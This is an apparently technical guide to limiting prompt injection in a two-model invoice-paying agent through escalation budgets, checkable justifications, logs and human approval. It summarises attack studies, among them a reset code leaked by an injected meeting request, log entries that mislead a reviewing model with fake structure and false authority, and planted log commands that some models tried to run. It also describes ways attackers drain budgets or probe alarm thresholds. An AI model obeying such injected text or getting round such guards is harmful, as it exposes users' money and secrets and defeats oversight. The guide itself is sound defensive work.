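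For a particular application, the share of unclear documents gives a better estimate. Of the 1,000 invoices in the earlier example, the reader could not classify 21, including the hostile one. If the assistant holds all 21 and a clerk spends three minutes on each, that adds about an hour of work, which a company may well accept. In the bug-fixing tests, by contrast, typed answers lost 42 of 180 repairs, and each may need hours of a programmer's time.

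The rule for when the assistant loses its payment tool has an even larger effect on how many invoices it can pay without help. If reading anything about an invoice removes the tool, the assistant can never pay one. If the assistant keeps the tool after reading typed answers and loses it only after reading free text, it can still pay the other 979 without help.

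## What does a fixed escalation budget limit?

A company that doesn't want to hold every unclear invoice can allow a few escalations and cap their total. The designer sets this cap, called an *escalation budget*, in advance, and a guard outside both models enforces it. The reader can still trigger an escalation by failing, but the budget limits how much it can send that way.

### How the guard keeps count

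Suppose the invoice assistant handles 20 invoices per session, where a session lasts from one clearing of the controller's context to the next. For each invoice, the controller may ask the category question up to five times, perhaps with a sharper scan each time, and may then ask once for the amount and date. The session has enough extra bits for the controller to ask all of these questions about two invoices.

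```
# Only the guard can change these values.
allowed_formats = {category, amount_and_date}     # no free text
extra_bits      = {document: 31.5, session: 63}   # beyond the first answer
escalations     = {document: 1,    session: 2}

request(document, question, format):
    if document is on hold, or format is not in allowed_formats:
        put document on hold
        return STOPPED

    if this is not the first category question about document:
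        cost  = log2(number of answers that format allows)
        wider = (format is amount_and_date)
        if cost exceeds either value in extra_bits,
           or wider and either value in escalations is 0:
            put document on hold
            return STOPPED
        subtract cost from both values in extra_bits    # charge first
        if wider: subtract 1 from both values in escalations

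    answer = ask_reader(document, question, format)
    if answer fits format: return answer
    return the format's failure value
```

The guard deducts an escalation from the budget before it queries the reader. If it deducted only for useful answers, a compromised reader could fail repeatedly without using up the budget, and the controller could still learn something from each failure. The record of the deduction also has to survive a crash. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime for agents that stores the record of each action before starting it, and an escalation guard can do the same. The guard must also handle simultaneous requests one at a time, or two of them could both use the last escalation.

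Only information that reaches the controller counts against the budget. Jacob and colleagues don't restrict what the controller sends to the reader, and the guard can likewise let the controller send a sharper scan or a fuller question without deducting anything. The same applies when the amount on a clear invoice goes to the payment tool as an opaque value. If the controller can open opaque values later, as it can with the `inspect` tool in FIDES, the guard should deduct from the budget when the controller opens one.

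The count is simplest if the reader cannot prolong the exchange. Girrens and Wang instruct their reader to return exactly one object in the required format and not to ask clarifying questions. The software also constrains the reply to that format, so a compromised reader can ask such a question only if the format includes a text field.

A designer could instead tell the controller to count its own escalations, but instructions did not reliably stop agents from escalating in tests by Parkinson and colleagues. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* divides the work among four roles. A planner drafts actions, a policy gate approves or rejects them, an executor performs only the approved ones, and an auditor reviews the record on a schedule. An escalation guard is a small policy gate, so the controller can propose a wider format but cannot approve it.

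### Counts, bits and formats

A guard can limit the number of escalations, the widest format or the total number of bits. Each limit leaves a different gap.

| What the guard limits | What this prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Number of escalations | Repeated widening | One 200-character reply, with about 1,314 bits |
| Widest format | A long message in one answer | Many narrow answers, over many retries and documents |
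| Total bits | A long message, however the reader divides it | A short piece of text, or a false "yes" |

Limiting the number of escalations does little until the designer has fixed the format they lead to. If the budget allows only one escalation but that escalation permits 200 characters of free text, the invoice's author needs only one more failure than usual to send the controller a message, and the budget prevents nothing that matters. Ten escalations to an amount and date would carry about 251 bits, less than a fifth of what the 200 characters can carry.

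A limit on bits still needs a list of permitted formats, because a short text can carry an attack. The Tensor Trust input that opened 43 accounts had 18 characters, which take about 118 bits. A limit of 120 bits would let that text through if the format allowed text. A controller would be much less likely to read amounts and dates with the same total number of bits as a claim or a command.

No budget prevents a false "yes", so the assistant still needs limits on payees and amounts.

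### How retries and documents add up

With the pseudocode's limits, the reader can give five category answers and one amount and date for a single invoice. Their widths add up to

5 × log₂ 3 + log₂ 36,500,000 ≈ 7.9 + 25.1 ≈ 33 bits.

One 200-character reply carries about 40 times as much.

It may seem risky to add widths when the controller chooses each question in light of earlier answers. The sum is still a valid upper limit, as a short argument shows. Imagine a reader that picks every answer at random, with equal chances. If the answers in one exchange allow *N₁*, *N₂*, …, *Nₖ* possibilities, that exchange has probability 1/(*N₁N₂…Nₖ*). If the guard never lets the charges exceed *B* bits, the probability is at least 2⁻ᴮ. The probabilities of all possible exchanges add up to 1, so there are at most 2ᴮ of them. A compromised reader therefore has at most *B* bits of choice. (This assumes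 that the controller cannot see how long the reader takes, because response times could carry further bits.)

The guard may deduct too many bits from the budget. If the controller stops at the first "yes" or "no", the exchange can end in only ten ways at the five category questions and 36,500,000 more at the amount and date, so its true width is about 25 bits. The guard deducts 33 because a controller that is a model might send more questions after a "yes".

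Deducting the average information per answer from the budget would be a worse mistake. *NIFuzz* (2025), a tool that estimates how much secret information a program reveals, includes a measure called *channel capacity*, which is calculated like width, for the most revealing case. In a worked example with four outputs, the capacity is 2 bits, while a measure that averages over the program's inputs gives 0.5 bits. Honest readers also convey less than the full width on average, since they rarely answer "cannot tell". But a compromised reader can choose any answer, so the guard has to deduct the capacity.

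A controller that handles many documents needs a limit on the total bits they carry, as well as a limit per document. Forty invoices at about 33 bits each carry about 1,322 bits, slightly more than the 200-character reply. A controller is less likely to find a message in a long series of categories, amounts and dates than to obey a sentence, but limiting the total is easier than proving that no model will ever decode such a message.

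Hu and colleagues likewise cap each hint but not the number of hints. A cap on the total might have little downside, because an honest reader stays silent at most steps.

The same question arises for every unit that a guard could count over.

| Counting per | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|
| Question | Fail until the controller rewords the question, which starts a new count |
| Document | Send more documents |
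| Sender | Write from more addresses |
| Task | Use a task that covers many documents, or leave text in the context for the next task |
| Session | Try again in the next session |

The limit per session matters most, because it covers everything that enters one controller context, whoever wrote it. In the pseudocode, the first answers about 20 invoices carry 31.7 bits and the extra questions add at most 63, so a session can carry at most about 95 bits. If each invoice were limited to about 33 bits and the session had no limit, 20 invoices could carry 661 bits.

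### Which document gets the escalation?

A budget limits how many escalations happen but does not ensure that the right documents get them. Dongol uses two small agents, each allowed to send one message per run, to demonstrate the equivalent problem for tool calls.

In *Budget Race*, the plan reads Alice's calendar and a password-reset code, then an email from the attacker. If the email is a meeting request, the plan replies with the calendar. The attacker sends a meeting request with an added instruction to include the reset code. The model follows this instruction before the plan reaches its own reply, so the one permitted message sends the reset code to the attacker. The guard then denies the planned reply and has worked as specified, since the agent sent only one message.

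*Budget First* reverses the order, sending the calendar before reading the email and showing it to Alice. Any injection then arrives after the budget is used up, and Dongol proves that the guard denies every injected request to send a message, whatever the message contains. In *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, Budget First also has relative integrity and relative robustness, while Budget Race has none of the three properties. But the reply in Budget First cannot depend on the email, so this order does not suit tasks where the agent must read a request before answering it.

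A compromised reader cannot use up an escalation budget directly. In Dongol's model of an agent with a separate reader, an injection can make an answer wrong but cannot add a call, because only the plan makes calls. But if the controller escalates after a failure, the reader can trigger an escalation by answering "cannot tell". If two hostile invoices come first in the queue, they use up both of the session's escalations.

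An escalation is a response to something the reader has seen, so Dongol's advice to spend a budget before untrusted content arrives does not transfer directly. The company can still decide in advance which invoices are eligible. For example, the guard could use the company's records to reserve one of the two escalations for established suppliers. It can also help if the assistant asks the first question about all 20 invoices and pays the clear ones before escalating the others. If the guard allows only as many payments as there are clear invoices, nothing that arrives later can trigger a payment. This applies Budget First to payments, but a person or a later session then has to pay any invoice that the escalations resolve.

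This order matters much more if a format allows free text. A controller that reads a hostile explanation may follow it, and can then make its own calls. Budget Race then applies unchanged. For instance, a cap of one payment would let the attacker's payment through and deny the honest one.

Dongol's proof doesn't supply the limit on bits either. Suppose a plan lets anyone email a guess at a secret code and get a reply saying whether it is right. An injection that makes the agent send the whole code counts as relatively secure, because the plan already lets an attacker distinguish any two codes by guessing one of them. Relative security compares which secrets an attacker could tell apart, not how much the attacker learns in one run, so a designer who needs a limit on bits has to calculate it separately.

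### Sub-agents and new sessions

Some controllers can start other agents to help them. If each new agent gets its own budget, a fixed budget does very little to limit the total number of escalations. A controller with two escalations that starts four helpers, each with two of its own, makes ten escalations available. The total may be higher if the helpers can start helpers too.

The remedy is to make each agent give its helpers a share of its own budget. Eisenach and colleagues call such a budget "lent, not minted". They prove that all the agents descended from one root agent can together spend no more than the root's budget. The proof covers a single batch of loans, and they note that later loans and returns need a further argument. Their theorem is about spending in general rather than answer formats, but the rule also works for bits. A controller with 63 extra bits could lend 31.5 to a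 helper and keep the rest.

A limit on the number of helpers should not depend on the agents' own software. *Quine* (2026) runs each agent as an ordinary operating-system process, so the kernel, the core of the operating system, limits the resources each agent uses. Even a faulty or hostile agent that keeps copying itself runs into the kernel's limit. But the kernel has no information about answer formats, so a separate guard still has to count bits.

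In L3M, a new agent can start from any point in another agent's history and inherit the conversation up to that point. Its context then includes any untrusted answers from that conversation, so its escalation budget should start reduced by the amount those answers used.

Starting a new session clears the old answers from the context. The guard can then restore the session's 63 extra bits, provided that the controller has no memory of earlier invoices or the guard counts loading that memory against the budget. But an attacker who fails in one session can try again in the next. If each session gave a 1% chance of success, 100 sessions would give a 63% chance of at least one success. The guard should therefore also keep a longer-term count for each sender that new sessions do not reset. The same applies when a system returns an agent to an earlier point in its conversation. This removes a hostile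 answer from the context, but if it also restored the used escalation to the budget, the attacker would have unlimited attempts.

### Counters that the agent can change

A counter does not limit an agent that can edit it. The GitHub Copilot flaw showed this in practice, because the agent could write to the file that controlled its own approvals. Visual Studio Code now makes the agent ask the user before editing such settings files. In L3M, only an agent's parent or a human can change the record that holds that agent's budget, and no agent can issue a grant to itself.

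An agent that can restore a backup or an earlier version of a project could reset an escalation counter, even a signed one. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* describes a similar attack on a device that issues one-time passwords and counts how many it has issued. If the counter is in ordinary storage, an attacker who controls that storage can put back an old copy. The device made that copy, so its encryption and authentication code are valid, and the device issues an old password again. The fix is to record the counter's version in memory that the attacker cannot roll back. The guard should keep the escalation counter in storage that the agent's tools cannot reach.

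An agent may also get its limit raised by asking another agent. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* cites an industry analysis that found separation of duties fails when agents can route approvals through one another. If a helper can approve a larger budget for the controller, hostile text that reaches either of them may be enough to raise the limit. The power to raise the limit should stay outside the group of agents that use the budget.

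The guard also has to count every route to the controller. Dongol's proof for Budget First covers injected messages, but it would not cover an injection that put a secret into an inbox request visible to the attacker. *PlanTwin* (2026) describes a system in which a cloud model plans tasks and a local program limits how much it discloses about each private object. A simpler method that removes personal details from text used only 16.5% of this disclosure budget, because it sent little of the structured data that the budget counted. But it scored 0.835 on a separate measure of leaked raw content, which the budget did not count. For the invoice assistant, an uncounted route could be an error message that quotes part of the invoice, or a file name that the supplier chose.

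### Attackers who use up the budget

An attacker may also want the budget to run out so that no escalations are left for honest invoices. In Budget Race, Alice's correspondent never receives the honest reply. The proofs do not address this harm. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* excludes availability because the reference agent may also refuse service.

The pseudocode limits the damage by not counting each invoice's first category question against the shared budget. Without that exception, two hostile invoices could use 33 bits each of a 95-bit session limit, leaving 29 bits for the other 18 invoices, which need 28.5 for their first answers. A third hostile invoice would leave some honest ones with no answer. With the exception, every invoice gets its first question, and running out of budget affects only the unclear ones.

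Suppose 2% of honest invoices are unclear. After two hostile invoices exhaust a session's budget, the remaining 18 include 0.36 unclear ones on average, and the guard puts those on hold. The attacker has to send 100 hostile invoices to do this in all 50 sessions that handle 1,000 invoices. About 18 honest invoices go on hold, which takes a clerk just under an hour at three minutes each. The 100 hostile invoices would take five hours if they also ended up on hold. Most of the clerk's extra time would therefore go to the hostile invoices, so the company should also limit how many held invoices one sender can place in the clerk's queue.

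Separate budgets per sender protect honest suppliers better than one shared budget, but if every new email address had its own allowance, an attacker could get more escalations by creating more addresses. The company could instead give each established supplier a separate allowance within the session limit and make all unknown senders share one. An attacker could then exhaust only the shared allowance, which honest new suppliers would also depend on.

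A shared budget can also reveal information. Dongol's strongest observer can see refusals, for example through a rate-limit counter. A supplier who can tell whether an unclear invoice was escalated can learn whether other suppliers have already used the budget. Separate allowances reduce this leak, as does sending every supplier the same receipt.

### Setting the number

The budget should cover most honest failures and little more. If 2% of honest invoices are unclear and the failures are independent, the probability of exactly *j* unclear ones in a session of 20 is

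C(20, *j*) × 0.02ʲ × 0.98²⁰⁻ʲ,

where C(20, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* invoices from 20. Adding these probabilities gives the share of sessions that a budget covers in full. Each additional invoice with all its extra questions costs about 31.5 bits.

| Unclear invoices the budget covers | Honest sessions covered in full | Most bits per session | Equivalent in printable characters |
|---|---|---|---|
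| 0 | 66.8% | 32 | 5 |
| 1 | 94.0% | 63 | 10 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 95 | 14 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 126 | 19 |

Raising the budget from one to two covers another 5.3% of sessions. Raising it from two to three adds the same number of bits but covers only another 0.6%. Two is a reasonable choice here, and so is one, since an invoice beyond the limit takes only three minutes of a clerk's time. A designer might accept a larger budget for software repair, where a lost repair may waste hours.

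Real failures often come in groups. A dirty scanner can make a whole day's invoices illegible, and one supplier's new layout can make the reader fail on every invoice that uses it. The formula then underestimates how often the budget runs out. But raising the budget enough to cover a dirty scanner would be a mistake, because more escalations would not fix the scanner and an attacker could use the extra ones on days when it works.

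Designers should measure honest failures on documents they trust, such as past invoices the company has checked. The live failure rate includes hostile documents, so if the guard set its limit from that rate, an attacker could raise the limit by sending unclear invoices for a few weeks. A person should make any change to the limit.

The measurement should also use the controller that the company will deploy. In tests of *PlanTwin* on 60 tasks, use of the disclosure budget averaged between 58% and 62% with four planning models, and no object exceeded its limit. The local program decided what to disclose, so the choice of planner made little difference. Controllers that choose when to escalate may differ much more, as the models did in the tests by Parkinson and colleagues. A company that changes its controller model should measure again, because a model that escalates readily may exhaust the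 budget on honest invoices.

### When the budget runs out

When the budget runs out, the guard has to stop work on that invoice. If it did anything more permissive, such as letting the controller read the invoice directly, an attacker would only have to keep failing until the budget ran out. A guard that allows requests when it crashes or times out has the same flaw.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues want no feedback loop between the reader and the controller. A budget allows a short loop, so its safety depends on that loop ending. Once the budget is spent, the guard should refuse every further request about the held invoice, even if the request is reworded or comes from a helper.

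The controller must be able to detect when the guard denies a call. In Dongol's example agents, a call returns the same value whether the guard allows or denies it, which simplifies the proofs. An invoice assistant built that way could record an unclear invoice as processed even though nobody had classified it. The pseudocode therefore returns a distinct value, `STOPPED`, when the guard denies a call, and the supplier never sees this value.

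A controller might still respond to `STOPPED` by guessing the category and paying, so putting an invoice on hold should also block the payment tool for that invoice until a person releases it. The block has to be in the guard because the controller's instructions may push it to finish the task.

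## What do written justifications and logs add?

An escalation budget limits how much a reader can send, but needless requests use it up too. A designer can therefore also require *justified escalation*. Before the guard widens a channel, the controller must state which fact it needs, why the current format cannot carry it, and the narrowest format that could. The guard then logs the request. Justifications can make each escalation smaller, and logs can expose repeated attacks and badly chosen formats, but neither stops an attacker who needs only one escalation.

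### Reasons that ordinary code can check

When the invoice assistant could not get a category, it eventually asked for a description, in up to 200 characters, of what the invoice seemed to be for. Under the new rule, it has to name the missing fact. If that is the type of work, and the company lists 50 types, the reader can pick one from the list, which takes 5.6 bits instead of up to 1,314 for a written description. If the assistant needs only the amount to find a matching order, it cannot ask for the date as well, so the request uses 16.6 bits instead of about 25.

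The guard can check a justification without understanding it if the controller picks each part from a list.

```
# The company writes this table. The models cannot change it.
narrowest = {
    amount:        whole number from 0 to 99,999    # 16.6 bits
    date:          any day in one year              #  8.5 bits
    order_number:  six digits                       # 19.9 bits
    type_of_work:  one of 50 listed types           #  5.6 bits
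}

justify(document, fact, obstacle, format):
    if fact is not in narrowest:         deny
    if format is not narrowest[fact]:    deny
    if obstacle does not match the guard's record
       of the last answer:               deny
    pass the request on to the budget check
```

The obstacle can be that the last format had no place for the fact, or that the reader answered "cannot tell". The guard can check its own records to confirm either one. A request for "more detail" fails because it doesn't specify a fact in the table. If the controller needs a fact that isn't in the table, the invoice goes on hold, and a person can decide later whether to add an entry.

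The guard cannot check whether the controller needs the fact. A compromised reader can still trigger an escalation by answering "cannot tell", which makes the stated obstacle true. The rule only limits what the escalation can carry. Requiring a reason might also make a controller escalate less often, but no published test seems to have measured this.

### What the log should record

A useful record lets a reviewer reconstruct the decision without relying on the controller's account of it. The guard should therefore fill in every field it can observe or calculate.

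| Field | Who fills it in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Record number and time | Guard | 2,031, at 10:42 |
| Session, document and sending address | Guard | Session 88, invoice 4417, the address the mail server reported |
| Free text already in the controller's context | Guard | None |
| Last format and answer | Guard | Category, "cannot tell" |
| Fact needed | Controller, from a list | Amount |
| Why the last format cannot carry it | Controller, from a list | No place for an amount |
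| Format requested | Controller, from a list | Whole number from 0 to 99,999 |
| Width, and budget left | Guard | 16.6 bits, 46.4 left in the session |
| Decision, and the rule behind it | Guard | Allowed, within budget |
| What happened next | Guard | Amount matched one order, invoice paid |
| Later finding | Clerk | Genuine invoice |

The sending address should come from the mail server rather than the invoice, because whoever wrote the invoice chose the name printed on it. The free-text field matters because a controller that has read text from a stranger may be repeating the stranger's reasons.

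The guard should log denied requests too, since a run of them may be the only trace of a failed attack. It should also write a short entry for every invoice that caused no escalation. Without those entries, a reviewer can count a supplier's escalations but cannot tell whether they came from ten invoices or a thousand.

### Why the reader's words cannot serve as the reason

The reader's answer might include a claim that the accounts department wants full explanations from this supplier. If the controller copies that claim into its justification, the supplier has helped to justify its own permission. This cannot happen when the controller picks its justification from lists. Some designers will want justifications written in ordinary sentences and judged by a second model, which is more flexible but may let the attacker's words reach the judge.

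*FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer for finance agents. A model judges each tool call before it runs, and hand-written rules give every step a risk score. If the scores of the last five steps add up to more than 1.0, a stronger model judges the step instead of a cheap one. The judge sees the user's message, the proposed call, up to two earlier steps and a list of the rules the agent's behaviour has triggered.

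The layer helped overall, cutting the attack success rate from 38.3% to 15.0% on a benchmark with 107 attacks and 107 legitimate tasks. The share of legitimate tasks approved fell only from 41.1% to 39.3%. On a larger set of 856 attacks, however, the layer let through 6 of 24 direct injections, whereas a simpler design, in which the cheap model judged every step, let through 2.

In one of the failures, a message asked the agent to change a violation recorded in an audit. The message supplied the whole tool call, including a "reason" field that called the change a correction of a data entry error. The weaker judge approved the first change. The risk scores then triggered a review by the stronger judge, which approved two more changes and a report because they matched the user's wish to correct a routine record. Jia and colleagues conclude that the attacker's reason and the audit details around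 it outweighed the evidence of risk.

The copied reason does not explain all six failures. In another failure, the attacker posed as a colleague who needed executives' pay data for an audit, and the risk scores stayed too low to bring in the stronger judge. The difference between 6 and 2 could also be chance, because the researchers ran each case once and all 24 come from three message templates in the benchmark. The judges were the older models GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The case is therefore better evidence that a judge can accept an attacker's reason than of how often judges do so.

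A stricter judge can also block legitimate work. Jia and colleagues also adapted two judges from earlier systems, which let through only 2.8% and 0.9% of attacks but approved just 8.4% of legitimate tasks. One of them often rejected legitimate steps because the agent had not yet collected the usual evidence. Such a judge would work especially badly for escalations, because a controller asks for a wider format when it lacks information.

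Jia and colleagues suggest that ordinary code should reject any message containing a ready-made tool call before a model judges it. An escalation guard could also reject a written justification that repeats a long run of words from the reader's answers. A controller that paraphrases the claim would get past this check, so lists remain the safer choice.

### When a model reviews the log

A company with many escalations may want a model to read the log and pick out the suspicious escalations. But the log can contain text the attacker wrote, such as an invoice's file name or a reader's explanation. Security teams already have this problem, because their logs record whatever an intruder typed as a username or web address.

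Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested whether text injected into logs could mislead GPT-4o mini when it reviewed them. They generated 200 log entries for each condition, 120 of which recorded attacks such as attempts to run commands on a server. They added a short injection to one field of each attack entry. The model had to classify the entries, summarise them or recommend a response. An injection succeeded if it made the model call an attack harmless, leave it out or play it down, or recommend doing nothing.

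The four kinds of injection were plain orders to ignore earlier instructions, false claims of authority, imitations of the log's structure (such as a fake end marker followed by a verdict), and orders disguised as encoded text. The last column below averages only the false claims and imitations, because the other two kinds almost never worked.

| Defence | Mean success, all four kinds | Mean success, false authority and fake structure |
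|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.6% | 50.5% |
| Fields marked as untrusted data | 17.3% | 33.2% |
| Marking and a keyword filter | 13.2% | 22.5% |
| Marking and a fixed set of outputs | 11.8% | 23.5% |

Even the defence that worked best on average let the better attacks succeed nearly one time in four. Restricting the model to a fixed set of outputs did not reliably help, because it could still choose the wrong one. False claims of authority led the model to classify 33% of attacks as harmless under this restriction, compared with 15% when the prompt only marked the fields as untrusted.

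Summaries were the most vulnerable task. With a plain prompt, fake structure succeeded 96% of the time. The summaries usually omitted the attack or softened its description, and almost never explicitly called it benign, so searching them for the word "benign" would have missed nearly every success. The study used one small model and artificial logs, so the exact rates may not carry over to current systems.

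Pandey and Bhujang recommend recording which field each piece of text came from, escaping raw text so that it cannot imitate the log's structure, and requiring the model to cite the fields behind any "harmless" verdict. A simpler precaution is possible for an escalation log: the reviewing model can see only the numbers and list choices, while the software stores the supplier's text separately for a person to read. This prevents the model from following instructions in the supplier's text, but the model may miss evidence that only the text contains.

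A reviewing model should have no tools that can make changes. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) planted commands in cloud logs and gave the logs to eight models acting as debugging assistants. The models tried to run the planted command in anywhere from 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). Devstral 2 justified running a command by saying that the log documented it as the solution. When told to report their findings without carrying out fixes, seven of the models had rates below 2%, but Llama still tried to run the command in 30.0% of trials.

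An escalation attack can bypass the guard through a log. Suppose the guard stores a reader's 200-character explanation in the log without showing it to the controller. If a maintenance agent with tools later reads the log, the supplier's text has reached a model with tools through a channel that no budget covers.

### Counting escalations by sender

The simplest review of a log is to count, which needs no model and cannot fall for a persuasive sentence. Suppose honest invoices cause an escalation 2% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that four or more of an honest sender's ten invoices do so is

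Σ C(10, *j*) × 0.02ʲ × 0.98¹⁰⁻ʲ, for *j* from 4 to 10, ≈ 0.00003,

or about 3 in 100,000. If 10,000 honest senders each send ten invoices, the company can expect 0.3 false alarms. A lower threshold catches more attackers but also flags more honest senders. The last column shows the chance of flagging an attacker who makes the reader fail on each invoice with a probability of one half, assuming that every failure leads to an escalation.

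| Escalations in ten invoices | Honest senders who reach this number | Expected false alarms among 10,000 | Chance of flagging the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 18.3% | 1,829 | 99.9% |
| 2 or more | 1.6% | 162 | 98.9% |
| 3 or more | 0.09% | 8.6 | 94.5% |
| 4 or more | 0.003% | 0.3 | 82.8% |

A threshold of three may be better than four here. Even if a clerk spends half an hour on each flagged sender, checking 8.6 false alarms takes just over four hours, and the company misses far fewer attackers of this kind.

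False alarms will probably be more common in practice than the table suggests, because one supplier's new layout can cause ten escalations in a row. The alarm would still be useful, since someone should fix the problem, but the response should be to check the invoices rather than accuse anyone. The counts also depend on the budget. If the guard holds a sender's invoices after two escalations, the log's count has to include the held invoices, or no sender will ever reach three.

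### What a count cannot catch

An attacker who needs only one escalation looks ordinary, because about 1,667 of the 10,000 honest senders also have exactly one. A clerk who spent three minutes on each sender with at least one escalation would need 91 hours, and the attacker's record would still look much like the others.

An attacker who needs several escalations can spread them over many addresses. The company can respond by counting escalations from all new senders together. In 1,000 invoices from new addresses, it should expect 20 escalations, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so 40 would be very unusual. But four or five extra escalations would be within normal variation.

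The alarm also comes after the attempts that triggered it. Suppose each escalation allows a short free-text answer with a 4.7% chance of misleading the controller, the rate Hu and colleagues measured over whole tasks with short hints. After four escalations, the attacker has a 17.5% chance of at least one success. If the payment has already gone out, the log can only help explain the loss.

Jia and colleagues measured how the timing of a check affects the success of attacks. When a strong judge examined each tool call before it ran, 17.8% of attacks succeeded. When the same judge examined each call afterwards, 38.3% succeeded, the same rate as with no judge. Delay made less difference to their full safety layer, which let 15.0% of attacks succeed when it checked calls before they ran and 19.6% when it checked them afterwards, because its warnings could still influence the agent's next steps.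 An invoice assistant can benefit in a similar way if an automatic check runs after the wider answer arrives but before the payment. A review at the end of the week is too late for this, which is a reason to consider requiring approval beforehand.

### What hospitals learned from overrides

Hospitals have long used this kind of arrangement. Many electronic record systems let staff override a restriction in an emergency if they give a reason, and the system logs the override for later review. People call this "breaking the glass", after the cover on a fire alarm. The arrangement works only if overrides are rare enough for someone to review them.

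Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined one hospital's access logs in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* and found overrides too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. The log was huge, and many of the recorded reasons were standard choices or uninformative, so reviewing it for misuse was not feasible. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cites a Norwegian study in which about 45% of users had authorised themselves to open records, and had done so for roughly half of 100,000 patient records. A simulation in *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* found that a large hospital could not review every such entry, and that checking even a few percent would take a great deal of work.

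*Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) studied a narrower case at a hospital in Porto. Portuguese law restricts genetic reports to a defined group of specialists. From May 2009, other staff who tried to open one saw a warning about the law and the possible consequences, and had to give a reason before continuing. By the end of 2012, they had made 5,608 attempts. They gave up after the warning in 45% of cases and continued in the rest.

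The warning therefore seems to have stopped many accesses, although Ferreira and colleagues could not tell why people gave up. Some may have thought the window was an error, since 93% of those who stopped closed the browser instead of pressing the button provided. We shouldn't expect the same effect from a controller, because a model doesn't face the disciplinary hearing or job loss that a doctor may fear. It receives the warning as another instruction, which it may or may not follow.

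The reasons were much less useful than the warning. Staff chose "urgency" for 40% of their overrides and claimed to belong to the authorised group for 27%. They wrote their own reasons for the rest, and in about half of those they said they were the patient's doctor and had requested the test. The three people who overrode the restriction most often each had a habitual answer, which gave no information about the particular case. One chose urgency 134 times, another claimed membership of the group all 131 times, and the third typed the same sentence 124 times.

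The escalation guard also has the controller pick its reasons from a list, but that list works differently from the Porto hospital's. At the hospital, every reason opened the same report, so staff lost nothing by choosing the quickest. In the guard, the stated fact determines the format, so a controller that always claims to need the amount will only ever get an amount.

A high volume of overrides is harder to avoid. In an hour, a clerk can review the 20 escalations expected from 1,000 invoices. If the controller escalated on half the invoices, the review would take 25 hours, and the clerk would probably start to skim. A fixed budget also helps here because it keeps the log short enough to read.

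Frequent overrides may also mean that the normal rule is wrong. In Porto, people outside the authorised group made 91% of attempts to open genetic reports after the warning began, and Ferreira and colleagues suggest that some of these people should have been in the group. Rostad and Edsberg found that the few informative reasons in their log gave starting points for meeting the same needs without overrides.

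An escalation log can serve the same purpose. Suppose 12 of the 20 escalations are requests for the type of work. The company can add that to the first question about every invoice, which adds 5.6 bits per invoice. The reader then answers it whether or not it can classify the invoice, so a compromised reader gains nothing there by failing. This may be the most valuable use of the log for a company whose attackers are few and careful.

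### Keeping refusals and logs from the sender

A log that helps the company can also help an attacker who sees it, even if it contains only refusals. In Dongol's model, a function called the *denial view* specifies what the attacker observes when the guard refuses a call, such as an error message or an entry in a public log. Under this model, the agent Permission Probe, whose refusals can reveal a user's secret setting, is secure against every attack if the attacker cannot see those refusals.

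A refusal can leak more if it repeats the request. Another of Dongol's agents has a reader that sees the user's private notes as well as the attacker's email, and a guard that refuses to send out anything derived from the notes, whatever the reader answers. But if the reader copies part of the notes into its answer and the refusal shows the request, the attacker can read that part in the refusal. Dongol therefore advises designers to keep refusals from revealing the request's arguments.

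An invoice assistant would break this rule if it told a supplier that it had refused a request because the amount exceeded the company's £10,000 limit. Even a refusal without a reason can help an attacker if the guard treats established suppliers differently, because the attacker can learn which of the addresses they control the company trusts. The sender should therefore see neither the decision nor the justification, and only reviewers should see the full record.

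Visible refusals also help an attacker learn how the alarm works. If the company writes to a supplier as soon as the third escalation triggers a review, an attacker with a few spare addresses can discover the threshold and stay at two. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their safety layer against attackers who know its rules and thresholds. A company should assume that someone will eventually learn its threshold. The alarm then loses most of its value against that attacker, but the budget still limits the bits even if the attacker knows the exact number.

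## When should a person approve the escalation itself?

A log records an escalation after it has happened. If the guard needs a person's approval first, the company can stop a suspicious escalation before the controller reads any of the answer. This works only if the person can tell which requests to refuse and gets few enough of them to keep checking them carefully.

### Approving a payment and approving an escalation

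Many agents already need a person's approval before they act. For example, a clerk might have to approve the invoice assistant's payment of £420 to a window cleaner. If an escalation needed approval, the clerk would instead decide whether the reader of invoice 4417 may send the controller up to 200 characters of text.

The request to escalate comes before the assistant asks about a payment, when the controller has seen only categories, amounts and dates. By the time the assistant asks about a payment, the controller may already be following the supplier's instructions. It could then make a series of requests that each look ordinary, or use tools that need no approval. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, ran scripted attacks against nine approval designs. Two attacks, one that split a payment into small pieces and one that wrote to the agent's memory, succeeded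 against all nine because the policy allowed those actions without a person's approval.

But an escalation is harder to judge than a payment. The clerk can check a payment against an order and the supplier's bank details, but an escalated question has no answer to check yet. A blurred invoice and a hostile one also lead to the same request, so a clerk who approved escalation for all 21 unclear invoices in the earlier example would be right about 20 of them but would also approve the attacker's request.

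The clerk can therefore help only by using information that the guard lacks. They may know that this window cleaner always sends bad scans, or they can phone the supplier. They can also open the invoice, but then they can probably choose the category themselves, which makes the escalation unnecessary.

### What the approver should see

The request should show the clerk what the escalation would allow and how much harm could follow.

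| Entry | Example | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Invoice 4417, from an address that first wrote two days ago | Mail server and company records |
| Question | "What is this invoice for?" | The exact text that the guard will send to the reader |
| Failed answers | Category: "cannot tell", twice | Guard's record |
| Proposed format | Up to 200 characters of free text, where the last format allowed three answers | Guard |
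| Controller's tools | Can pay any approved supplier up to £10,000 | Guard's settings |
| Free text the controller has already read | None | Guard's record |

The list of tools is easy to forget, but it determines the worst case.

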